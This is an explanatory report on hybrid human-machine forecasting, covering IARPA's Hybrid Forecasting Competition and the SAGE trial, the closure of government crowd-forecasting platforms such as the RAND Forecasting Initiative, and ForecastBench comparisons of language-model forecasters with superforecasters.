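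## The Hybrid Forecasting Competition: people with machine models

ACE showed how to get accurate forecasts from a crowd of people. IARPA's next program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether statistical models could make such a crowd more accurate. The program, announced in August 2017 (IARPA 2017), paid research teams to build systems for making hybrid forecasts, which combine human judgment with a model's output. Models can process large amounts of data quickly and consistently, while people can forecast events for which little data exists. The program ended in May 2020, and IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that it increased accuracy by 10 percent over the best human-only method. It is less clear how much of that gain came from the models.

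The best-documented system is SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), built by a team led by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. SAGE was more accurate than two competing systems in 2019, according to a university article, *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020).

### The 2019 trial

SAGE's main test ran from April to November 2019. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,085 people forecast 398 questions, which stayed open for an average of 87 days. About 45 percent of the questions asked about a regularly published number, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The others asked about events such as elections and leaders' resignations. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier example of an event question, which asked whether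 Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged military attack before February 2019.

The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Those on SAGE earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win up to $200 at the middle and end of the trial. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. A separate testing team ran a control group, drawn from the same pool of workers, on a different platform.

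| Group | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | The question, with no charts or models |
| Charts | 190 | A chart of past values and related news articles |
| Model | 158 | The chart with a model's forecast added |
| Adjustable models | 199 | The chart with a choice of models and settings, and a way to change the forecast |

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, so on the other questions the three SAGE groups saw much the same thing. Comparisons with the control group are harder to interpret, because SAGE also had its own training course and method of recommending questions.

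### Why simple models did best

SAGE's main models forecast a number from its own past values. The "model" group saw forecasts from ARIMA, a standard method that predicts the next value from recent values and recent prediction errors. People in the "adjustable models" group could also choose alternatives such as exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent values than to older ones, or a random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast for the next one.

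The software then had to turn a predicted number into a probability for each answer. One question asked whether Japan's Nikkei 225 stock index would close below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, or above 21,750. Suppose a model predicts 21,150 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600. The middle answer covers one standard deviation on either side of the prediction, so it gets about 68 percent, and the other two get about 16 percent each.

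Questions such as the one about Pakistan had no series of numbers to extend. For these, SAGE looked up similar events in the ICEWS data and showed people how often they had happened. The team also built models to forecast some of these questions, but the models either covered very few of them or were inaccurate.

The best model was an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which the team picked from 28 candidates. It clearly beat a neural network. The competition's rules required automatic forecasts, so nobody could adjust a model by hand for a particular question. Teams sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before questions about it opened. Complex models have more settings to estimate, and for the first several months too few questions had closed to show which settings worked. Benjamin and colleagues caution that the results may not apply where researchers have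 time to tune a model to one kind of data, as the builders of civil war models do.

On the 153 questions where a full comparison was possible, both ARIMA and the best model were more accurate than the average forecast of people who had not seen a model. Both models were slightly less accurate than the best weighted combination of those people's forecasts, partly because of a few very bad model forecasts.

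The models and the crowd also tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between the best model's scores and the crowd's across questions was only 0.3. This was promising for hybrid forecasts, because different mistakes tend to cancel out.

### How much weight to give a model

SAGE first combined the human forecasts, using a method similar to the Good Judgment Project's. It kept only the most recent 40 percent of forecasts on each question and gave extra weight to people who updated often and in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations with sources and figures.

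In the best-performing version, a model's forecast then counted as much as those of eight people of average skill if the question had a series of past values. On other questions, where the models were cruder, it counted as much as four people. If n people of average skill have answered a question of the first kind, then

model's share of the combined forecast = 8 / (8 + n)

The model's share of the weight is 25 percent with 24 people but 80 percent with only two. The team's earlier rule might give the model a quarter of the crowd's weight, or 20 percent of the total, however few people had answered. The new rule gave the model the most weight when human forecasts were few, out of date, or made by people with poor records. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the competition to test a simpler rule, in which a second person decides whenever the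 first person and the machine disagree.

### Where the improvement came from

SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. That was 9.8 percent lower than the 0.3398 scored by the best method that used only the control group. The difference was about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much scores varied from question to question. Each score is for the best of up to 40 official methods, chosen in hindsight, so both probably make the methods look slightly better than they were. Among the experimental methods, which allowed riskier ideas, SAGE's lead was about 8 percent.

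Forecasters also received partial credit for near misses on questions whose answers have a natural order. For the Nikkei question, the scorers would calculate one Brier score for whether the index closed below 20,550 and another for whether it closed above 21,750, and average the two. If the index closed above 21,750, a forecaster certain of the middle answer would score 1, and one certain of the lowest would score 2. Both would score 2 under the ordinary Brier score.

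The researchers reran the forecasts to see how much each part of the system had contributed to its lead of 0.0333:

| Forecasts and method | Lead over the control method | Share of the full lead |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined with SAGE's method | About 0.010 | 31% |
| The same method, with SAGE users' forecasts added | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same method and people, with model forecasts added | 0.033 | 100% |

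Nearly a third of the improvement therefore came from combining the control group's own forecasts better, not from models. The main change was to extremize them less. The best method made the combined forecasts more cautious at the start of the season and extremized them only lightly by the end.

Two-thirds of the improvement came from adding SAGE's 547 forecasters to the control group's 538. The larger crowd may explain some of this. The control group had already made about 200 forecasts per question, so doubling its size probably did little to cancel random errors, but it gave the algorithm more top forecasters to favor. SAGE's training may also have helped.

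The models could have contributed at this stage too, because 357 of the SAGE forecasters could see model forecasts before giving their own. The models' share of the improvement was only the last 3 percent if seeing those forecasts made no difference, and 69 percent if it explained everything that SAGE's forecasters added.

To better isolate the models' effect, the researchers looked only at questions for which their strongest model was available. The combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts had a Brier score 6 percent better than those of people who could not. Adding the model's own forecast to the combination improved the score by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself, though the gains were consistent throughout the competition. The models probably helped a little, but the trial does not show that they produced most of the 10 percent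 gain.

### Who benefited from seeing a model

To compare individual forecasters fairly, the researchers rescaled each question's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are still better, and the cutoff for the best quarter shows how well the stronger forecasts did.

| Group | Average | Median | Cutoff for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
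| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best average and the best median, so a typical person did not benefit from SAGE's charts and models. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The difference among skilled forecasters was largest on questions with charts, where they scored −0.618 in the "model" group and −0.545 in the control group. However, the "model" group's scores were also the most spread out, with worse scores at the bottom, which suggests that the wider spread partly explains its better top scores. Some people may have learned from the model while others made mistakes by following it.

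The "adjustable models" group tested a remedy for algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice after seeing it make errors they would forgive in a human adviser. In earlier experiments, people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could change its output slightly. But on SAGE, people rarely used the extra options, and the group did not do well on the questions where those options were available.

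Training worked better. The researchers randomly assigned people to take a course of about 30 minutes or to read popular articles about forecasting. The course used cartoon characters to teach probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. Afterward, the trained people were more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average trained person would have beaten about 71 percent of the untrained ones. People who saw an animated version of the course did better than those who saw still pictures. The course taught general forecasting skills as well as how to use the models, so it's unclear which lessons mattered.

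### How far people moved toward the model

A 2018 trial of the same system had given a less favorable picture of the models. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) compared forecasts from unpaid volunteers, paid Mechanical Turk workers and the ARIMA model. On the 49 questions the model answered, it scored 0.39, about the same as the paid workers. The volunteers did better, with lower scores of 0.23 to 0.32 depending on their group. Overall, people seemed to forecast slightly better when they saw a chart and slightly worse when they saw a model's forecast.

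There is a reason to doubt that the models did any harm, which is that the volunteers' groups also differed on questions where there was no chart or model to see:

| What the volunteers could see | Brier score, questions with no data | Brier score, questions with a chart and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Chart | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Chart and model | 0.38 | 0.32 |

On questions with no data, the volunteers who could see model forecasts did 0.07 points worse than those who saw nothing extra, compared with only 0.04 points worse on questions with a model. The group may simply have had weaker forecasters. Beger and Ward considered whether charts had taught people the habit of checking past data, which then helped them on other questions too, but they could not explain why the chart-only group had done so well.

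Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, used volunteers' forecasts from 2018 to estimate how much a model changed people's minds. All the volunteers in this study saw charts of past data, and a randomly chosen group also saw ARIMA forecasts. The researchers treated each forecast in that group as a weighted average:

forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model's forecast

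If α is 1, the person ignored the model, and if it is 0, the person copied it. The researchers could not observe what people would have believed without the model, so they estimated it from the group that saw only charts. On average, α was 0.86, so someone who believed an event had a 40 percent chance and saw a model forecast of 80 percent would end up at about 46 percent.

This could mean that people distrusted the model or that they were confident in their own views, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations. People gave a model more weight when it supported what they already thought, and this bias was almost twice as strong among less skilled forecasters. They also trusted a model less after it had performed poorly.

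The more skilled half of the forecasters gave the model about 15 percent of the weight, compared with 7 percent among the rest. They were also better at recognizing when the model was likely to help, while the researchers found no clear sign of this ability among the less skilled. This fits the later finding that only skilled people benefited from seeing model forecasts.

When Abeliuk and colleagues simulated forecasters trusting the models more, accuracy improved on questions where the model was better than most people but fell where it was worse, and the losses were at least as large as the gains. People's caution was reasonable because the model was not generally better than they were. The researchers suggested telling forecasters how well a model could be expected to do on each type of question.

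Showing people a model's forecast and then adding it to the combined forecast also counts it twice. Suppose the paid workers in 2019 gave the model 14 percent of the weight in their own forecasts, as the volunteers had. With 24 average forecasters and a 25 percent share for the model, its total influence would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.14, or more than 35 percent. An error in the model's data would then affect the human forecasts as well as the model's own.

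### Wrong data

Such errors were common. In 2018, one question was about how much oil Iraq would produce that May. OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, published the official figures in monthly PDF reports that software had trouble reading. The team used another source, whose figures put Iraq's production in the wrong answer category. Volunteers who saw both the chart and the model's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for those who saw neither. But volunteers who saw only the misleading chart had the best score, 0.07. The two better scores are each based on just five forecasts, so the example is better evidence of how bad data can get into a system than of how people react to it.

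Bad data caused most of the poor forecasts, although the team expected in 2019 that choosing the right model would be the hard part. OPEC and the OECD sometimes changed past figures when they released new ones. Technical faults also distorted the team's counts of violent events from ACLED, a database of political violence. A faulty series tended to produce an extreme forecast, which was occasionally very good by luck but more often very bad. Finding the fault usually required rebuilding the series by hand from the original source.

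Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. They also looked for types of question on which models reliably beat people, or people reliably beat models, and found no clear pattern. Late in the trial, they had enough results to train a filter to predict which model forecasts would be worse than giving every answer the same probability. Given one such forecast and one better forecast, the filter would identify the worse one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They thought the filter might have been good enough to use if the trial had continued.

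The models did have an advantage when the data took work to assemble. In the 2018 trial, the model beat both volunteers and paid workers on questions about killings by the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram and about hacking incidents. Forecasters had to add up individual events to get a useful series for these questions, and many people could not easily do that. People did better on questions about oil production, food prices and financial data. They could follow news during the month, while a model that used monthly figures might update its forecast only once or twice before a question closed.

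### When there are too few people

Models were more valuable when human forecasts were scarce. The researchers simulated a shortage by deleting the forecasts of randomly chosen people. As they deleted more, the combined human forecast became less accurate, but accuracy fell less when they added the model's forecast. This matters to an intelligence agency, which may have hundreds of questions and only a few analysts who know about each one. But the test covered only questions for which the strongest model was available, so it does not show that models can replace people on questions about coups or peace talks.

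To make better use of people's time, SAGE's software also recommended questions to each person based on their past choices and performance, and hid questions that already had plenty of answers. By the end of the trial, people who received these recommendations had Brier scores about 7 percent lower than those who saw a standard list.

In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly removed the worst performers and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the combined Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38 percent of the forecasts. When they removed 38 percent of the forecasts at random, the score worsened slightly, to 0.402. An agency might therefore gain as much from deciding who should answer which questions as from adding a model.

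### The open challenges

IARPA also invited outsiders to try to beat its methods. In the first contest, held in 2018 with $200,000 in prizes, entrants received a stream of human forecasts and could add data or models. According to IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, the baseline was a weighted and extremized combination of the same human forecasts, based on the best method from ACE. To win one of the five main prizes, an entrant had to beat the baseline on more than half of the questions it attempted. A week before the contest ended, IARPA added smaller "second chance" prizes for entrants who had beaten the baseline on only a third of their questions, in case fewer than five qualified for the main prizes.

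The team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory placed first among 17 teams on 165 questions. It did not win the bonus for beating both the baseline and the best system in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, but the second-place team, BEEFERS, won an equivalent bonus. The results differed because the main ranking added up each team's daily lead over the baseline, so long questions counted more, while the bonuses depended on the average score across questions.

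IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, which describes the follow-up contest, states that no method in the first contest was significantly better than the baseline. Most entrants had used only the human forecasts and looked for better ways to weight them. For example, a Swiss team changed the weights over time and won the category for European economic questions, according to EPFL's *PhD students win the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge* (2018). Only two entrants had used outside data or models, with mixed success. IARPA concluded that weighting and extremizing alone were very unlikely to bring further significant gains.

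The second contest, in 2019, had 304 scored questions and $250,000 in prizes. IARPA paid bonuses according to how far each winner beat the baseline, so the payouts reveal the approximate leads:

| Place | Basic prize | Total payout | Implied improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $33,000 | $69,923 | At least 20% |
| 2nd | $22,000 | $49,692 | 15–20% |
| 3rd | $15,000 | $42,692 | 15–20% |
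| 4th | $10,000 | $28,462 | 10–15% |
| 5th | $7,500 | $16,731 | 5–10% |

These leads are larger than SAGE's 10 percent, but the two contests used different questions, and their baselines may not have been equally strong. The announcement of the winners did not describe their methods, and the rules allowed entrants to rely on their own judgment, so the results may not be due to models. IARPA had thought it extremely unlikely that one very good forecaster, or a small group, could match the baseline on so many questions, but the published results do not rule this out.

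## How governments used the forecasts, and why platforms closed

Very few forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market reached policymakers in its ten years. Samotin and colleagues report one insider's estimate that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports. The Good Judgment Project's methods had even less effect. Agencies circulated the project's training course, but none of the 25 people the researchers interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts from prediction polls in a finished report.

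### A market without an owner

The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, at first agreed to bring the market's forecasts into intelligence reports, but later handed the job back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their research mandate. Funding ran out in 2020. The legal problem was that agencies were allowed to use the forecasts but not required to. One interviewee thought that new tools survive in government only if a law requires them.

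Other forecasting programs ended in much the same way. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) summarize three reasons for this from an earlier report by their research center, Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. First, some programs had no clear user in mind. Second, a better probability is harder to show off than a stealth aircraft. Third, the offices that might adopt a technology want a more finished product than research agencies will pay to develop, which creates what defense officials call a "valley of death" between research and regular use.

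### What the interviewees blamed

Samotin and her colleagues held their interviews between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser and had typically spent 12 years in government. The researchers found most of them through forecasting projects and academic contacts, so the interviewees knew more about the platforms than most officials would. The main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage. The researchers sorted the answers under five obstacles they had chosen beforehand, sometimes placing one answer under several.

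| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 25) | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | No office was in charge, and analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 14 | Policymakers could not act on a bare probability |
| Perceived accuracy | 12 | Analysts and policymakers did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
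| Lack of transparency | 2 | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The order of the top three means little, since the counts for the first two differ by only one person. The categories also overlap. Many interviewees said a forecasting platform needs a powerful sponsor, which the researchers counted under lack of interest, though a sponsor would also solve bureaucratic problems.

The individual complaints are more informative. One analyst had thought the market was for bored colleagues without a real job. Another interviewee said market forecasts were hard to cite under the sourcing rules for finished reports. Others said analysts might fear a record of their mistakes, or that middle managers disliked a system that gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight.

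### The design they recommended

Ciocca and colleagues seem to have used the same 25 interviews, because several quotations in the two papers are nearly identical. The papers therefore don't independently confirm each other. The Perry World House report made six recommendations for a new American platform:

- state likelihood in percentages instead of words
- build both a classified and an unclassified version, possibly open to allies
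- put the platform in a central office, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- use a prediction poll instead of a market
- explain who made each forecast and why
- write forecasts into the official standards for analysis

They also wanted policymakers to submit questions, with an editor to make the wording precise. This would help answer the complaint that earlier platforms asked questions that were easy to score rather than ones officials needed answered.

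Interviewees disagreed about whether a forecasting platform should be classified. Of the 18 who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six favored the compromise of building both. An unclassified platform can recruit more people and include allies more easily, but its opponents worried about leaks. A classified platform can include questions about sensitive subjects.

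Fifteen of the 25 would have required analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One supporter thought this would keep inconvenient views from disappearing as a report moved up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. Ciocca and her coauthors suggested a milder rule that would let analysts leave the forecast out but still require them to explain any disagreement with it. That rule would be hard to enforce, because an analyst could avoid the explanation by never looking at the forecast.

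Many interviewees thought it would help more if a senior official asked to see the forecasts. One suggested including some in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, so that other offices would want their own forecasts included. Another thought a few stories about forecasts changing decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study. He may have been right, but such stories are poor evidence of accuracy unless someone also counts the forecasts that failed.

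On average, the interviewees gave a 74 percent probability that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. This forecast will be hard to score because "adopt" could mean anything from running a pilot to using the results in the president's briefings.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Ciocca and her coauthors presented the Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. The British government launched this forecasting tournament in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), the forecasters include civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. They have answered questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, how much Arctic sea ice will shrink and how far COVID rates will fall. They may use only public information, and the site ranks them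 by accuracy but offers no prizes.

In its first year, Cosmic Bazaar collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries. By November 2021 the total was 19,000. Officials will therefore volunteer for a contest that scores them, at least when they can do so anonymously. But only about 200 people took part regularly each month, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. Each open question received an average of roughly 24 new or updated forecasts a month in the first year. A crowd of that size can still forecast well, but it includes few specialists in any one subject.

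Little is publicly known about how accurate or useful the forecasts have been. Ciocca and colleagues praise the platform's "amazing results", but the results they cite are the numbers of participants and forecasts. They give no Brier score, no comparison with ordinary British intelligence reports and no example of a decision that a forecast influenced. By that standard, the American market would also have looked like a success, because it had thousands of participants.

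### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The main American successor began outside the government. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a pilot called Foretell, which tied crowd forecasts to larger questions about technology policy. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* reported that the center described three possible futures for the AI industry and for tensions between the United States and China. In one, the tensions eased as the industry grew worldwide, and in another, globalization broke down. Forecasts that can be scored within months can give early signs of which future is becoming more likely.

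Foretell then became INFER, run by the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security with the software company Cultivate Labs. In 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, had announced that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. INFER's public site opened in February 2022 with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Two more platforms were supposed to follow that year for civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

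RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, took over INFER with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. A group of 50 top performers consistently beat the other forecasters, and RAND hired six of them to advise its analysts.

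The initiative worked more closely with its users than the prediction market had. RAND researchers commissioned forecasts on Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election, on security in Africa and on China's chip industry. An unnamed government client asked about economic crises, fighting in Syria and the risk of hostile action in the South China Sea. But the overview mostly describes how researchers planned to use the forecasts in later studies and commentaries, and it doesn't mention any policy that a forecast changed.

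In May 2025 RAND was still promoting the RAND Forecasting Initiative and its aim of becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since shut down, and its website is now a read-only archive that gives no closing date or reason. The site lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored. These totals cover seven seasons, so they probably include Foretell and INFER. AI researchers had used the platform's questions to test language models.

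Several people interviewed in 2021–22 had wanted to know the reasoning behind a probability, but the older market didn't collect forecasters' reasoning systematically. On the new platform, forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations, more than nine for every ten forecasts. That was about 450 per question, so someone would have had to summarize them before a busy official could use them.

### RAND's 2026 papers

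RAND continued to publish on forecasting. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, advise analysts to combine forecasting with methods they already use. These include scenario planning, in which analysts describe several possible futures, and red teaming, in which some argue an adversary's side. For example, analysts who have written a scenario about a blockade of Taiwan could forecast whether China will hold a large naval exercise by a certain date and watch whether the probability rises.

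The paper, published that May, presents forecasting as a supplement to existing analysis rather than a replacement. This should make analysts less wary of it, although busy analysts can easily skip something optional. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a related RAND project with the forecasting site Metaculus that also combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

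RAND also compared a crowd with a group of experts. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* deals with China's attempt to build its own machines for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's lithography leap* introduces two questions the initiative asked its crowd on the subject. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

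According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), both groups forecast whether China could make advanced lithography machines by 2026 and by 2030. They named similar factors, and the experts were slightly more accurate. The study came out in May 2026, before the 2030 forecasts could be scored, so the experts' lead must rest on the 2026 forecasts. One or two outcomes are far too few to show that workshops are more accurate than crowds. An agency could reasonably choose between them based on cost and whether it wants a discussion or a number it can update daily.

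### Fear of scores or the wrong questions

Advocates of crowd forecasting often attribute its weak uptake to analysts not wanting their accuracy measured, and the interviews give this some support. One person speculated that mid-level officials feared "a system of accountability", and another said that analysts were afraid of being second-guessed. But some of the 15 people who cited bureaucratic politics meant only that no office was responsible for the platform or that analysts had no time set aside for it.

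Thousands of American and British officials also volunteered to join platforms that scored their forecasts, and the scores did not decide their promotions. Analysts may accept a private score but resist a forecast printed next to their own judgment in a report, where their superiors can compare the two. That would explain why few people cited the forecasts even though many made them.

Other interviewees thought the forecasts didn't answer policymakers' questions. One said that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. Some do, such as whether to evacuate an embassy. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine differences in probability influenced national security professionals' decisions. The objection is stronger when an official is choosing between policies, because knowing the chance of a coup doesn't help the official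 work out whether cutting off aid would make one more likely.

Forecasts by outsiders help test the two explanations, because they do not create a record of any analyst's mistakes. If fear of scores were the main obstacle, agencies should have used outsiders' forecasts more readily than those from their own market. Yet none of the interviewees knew of a finished report that used the Good Judgment Project's methods to produce a forecast, and the RAND platform closed even though most of its users were outsiders. This suggests that fear of scores was not the main obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an outsider's forecast can still embarrass an analyst who disagrees with it, and RAND may have closed its platform for unrelated reasons such as money.

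Ignorance of the platforms' accuracy is a weaker explanation for the later closures. One interviewee thought the market had come too early, before Tetlock's *Superforecasting* made the results famous in 2015. But the market ran for five years after the book appeared, and RAND's platform benefited from the publicity. RAND's platform also had a prominent supporter in the company's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had presented the ACE program to prospective research teams in 2010. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), a memo urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to use crowd forecasts, quotes him as saying that slightly better forecasts of strategies could be worth tens of billions of dollars. However, Matheny was supplying forecasts, while the sponsor the interviewees had in mind was a senior official who would request them and keep paying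 for them.

The platforms therefore most likely closed because no office both had a use for the forecasts and was responsible for maintaining the platform. Better questions would have helped, but the RAND initiative let its clients shape the questions and still did not last.

### Adopting AI in 2026

The agencies are adopting AI faster. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that the CIA has restructured its technology and purchasing offices to buy commercial tools more quickly and make better use of data. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026). Collins's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that by September the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence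 Agency were also making changes to speed up adoption.

Intelligence officers are debating what this means for analysis. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, that without radical change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices. In the same journal, Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as a form of delegation, since policymakers rely on others to observe and interpret what they can't see for themselves. Someone who delegates a forecast to an analyst or a machine needs a record of past forecasts to know how far to trust the next one.

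These public statements are about speed, purchasing and organization, and no agency appears to have published accuracy scores for analysis done with AI. The agencies may keep such scores secret, but they had no systematic record of their human analysts' accuracy to compare them with. Without that record, they would find it hard to follow the advice in DiMolfetta's headline to "course correct".

AI could let agencies get forecasts on many more questions than the older platforms could handle. Cosmic Bazaar had 30 to 40 questions open at a time, and RAND's forecasters answered 124 in a year, so most of what officials wanted to know was never put to forecasters. An AI forecaster could answer a policymaker's question the same day with a probability and reasons. The agency would still need someone to word the question precisely, record the answer and compare it with the outcome months later.

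## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

Since 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Philip Tetlock, has compared language models with superforecasters on its ForecastBench leaderboard. The superforecasters were clearly ahead at first, but by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically tied with them. Critics doubt that this shows good judgment, because the systems receive a market price for half of the questions and can score well by repeating it.

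### How an AI forecaster works

A language model's knowledge of the world stops when its training ends, so an AI forecaster has to look up recent news before it gives a probability. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described how a system from the startup Cassi AI does this. One ForecastBench question, which came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June 2 and September 30, 2025. Cassi's system would handle it roughly like this:

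1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones, such as how many soldiers died in earlier clashes, and writes search queries for them.
2. A search service fetches current articles.
3. The system drops articles that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several models read the rest and make their own forecasts. The version from late 2025 used o3 and GPT-5, both made by OpenAI.
5. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on one probability.
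6. The system compares this probability with the forecast on the platform that the question came from. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the case and may change the answer.

The last step alone improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. (All Brier scores here are on the 0 to 1 scale.) Elon Musk's company xAI used a much simpler method. It gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running code, and averaged eight forecasts. In January 2026 the two systems tied for best AI entrant, so it isn't clear how much Cassi's extra steps helped.

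Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that does more to reconcile forecasts. Ten copies of a model search the news separately, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. A supervisor model then looks for points where the ten disagree, such as the base rate, and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised probability if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the plain average of the ten forecasts.

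The final step is extremizing, which moves forecasts away from 50 percent, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. The models often gave about 60 percent when 85 percent was warranted. The system multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by the square root of 3 (about 1.73), which turns 75 percent into 87 percent.

On questions from 2024, a single forecast scored 0.118 on average, and the average of ten scored 0.114. The supervisor improved this to 0.1125, but extremizing the plain average, as the Good Judgment Project had done, improved it to 0.1076. A supervisor that could read the ten forecasts but not search for more information did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Newer models may need less correction. Cassi found its models' forecasts well calibrated and doesn't adjust them.

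Search is essential for questions about current events. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets without giving it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, a worse score than it would have earned by always answering "50 percent".

### Questions and scores

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, October 2025). Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data. One asked whether the conflict database ACLED would show more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than the country's average over the previous year. The other half are market questions from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the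 RAND Forecasting Initiative. These include questions about one-off events, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Researchers call each platform's current forecast the "market price", although some platforms are prediction polls.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original rules. The institute draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, and AI teams receive them 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time for people to answer by hand. A dataset question can ask for forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due, so no model can have learned them in training.

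The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was significantly more accurate than the best of the 17 language models tested at the time. The leading models did about as well as the public.

Later AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day that forecasts are due:

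adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here m is the market price, and p and o are the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score. Suppose the price is 30 percent, a forecaster says 50 percent, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.25 and the market's is 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.24. A score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters answered 57 market questions whose outcomes were known by August 2026. Dominus calculates that their error on these questions averaged 0.0830 and the market's 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173.

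Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses all the scores to estimate every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill together. This is like comparing two chess players who have never played each other by looking at their results against the same opponents. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so comparing them depends entirely on the models that came in between.

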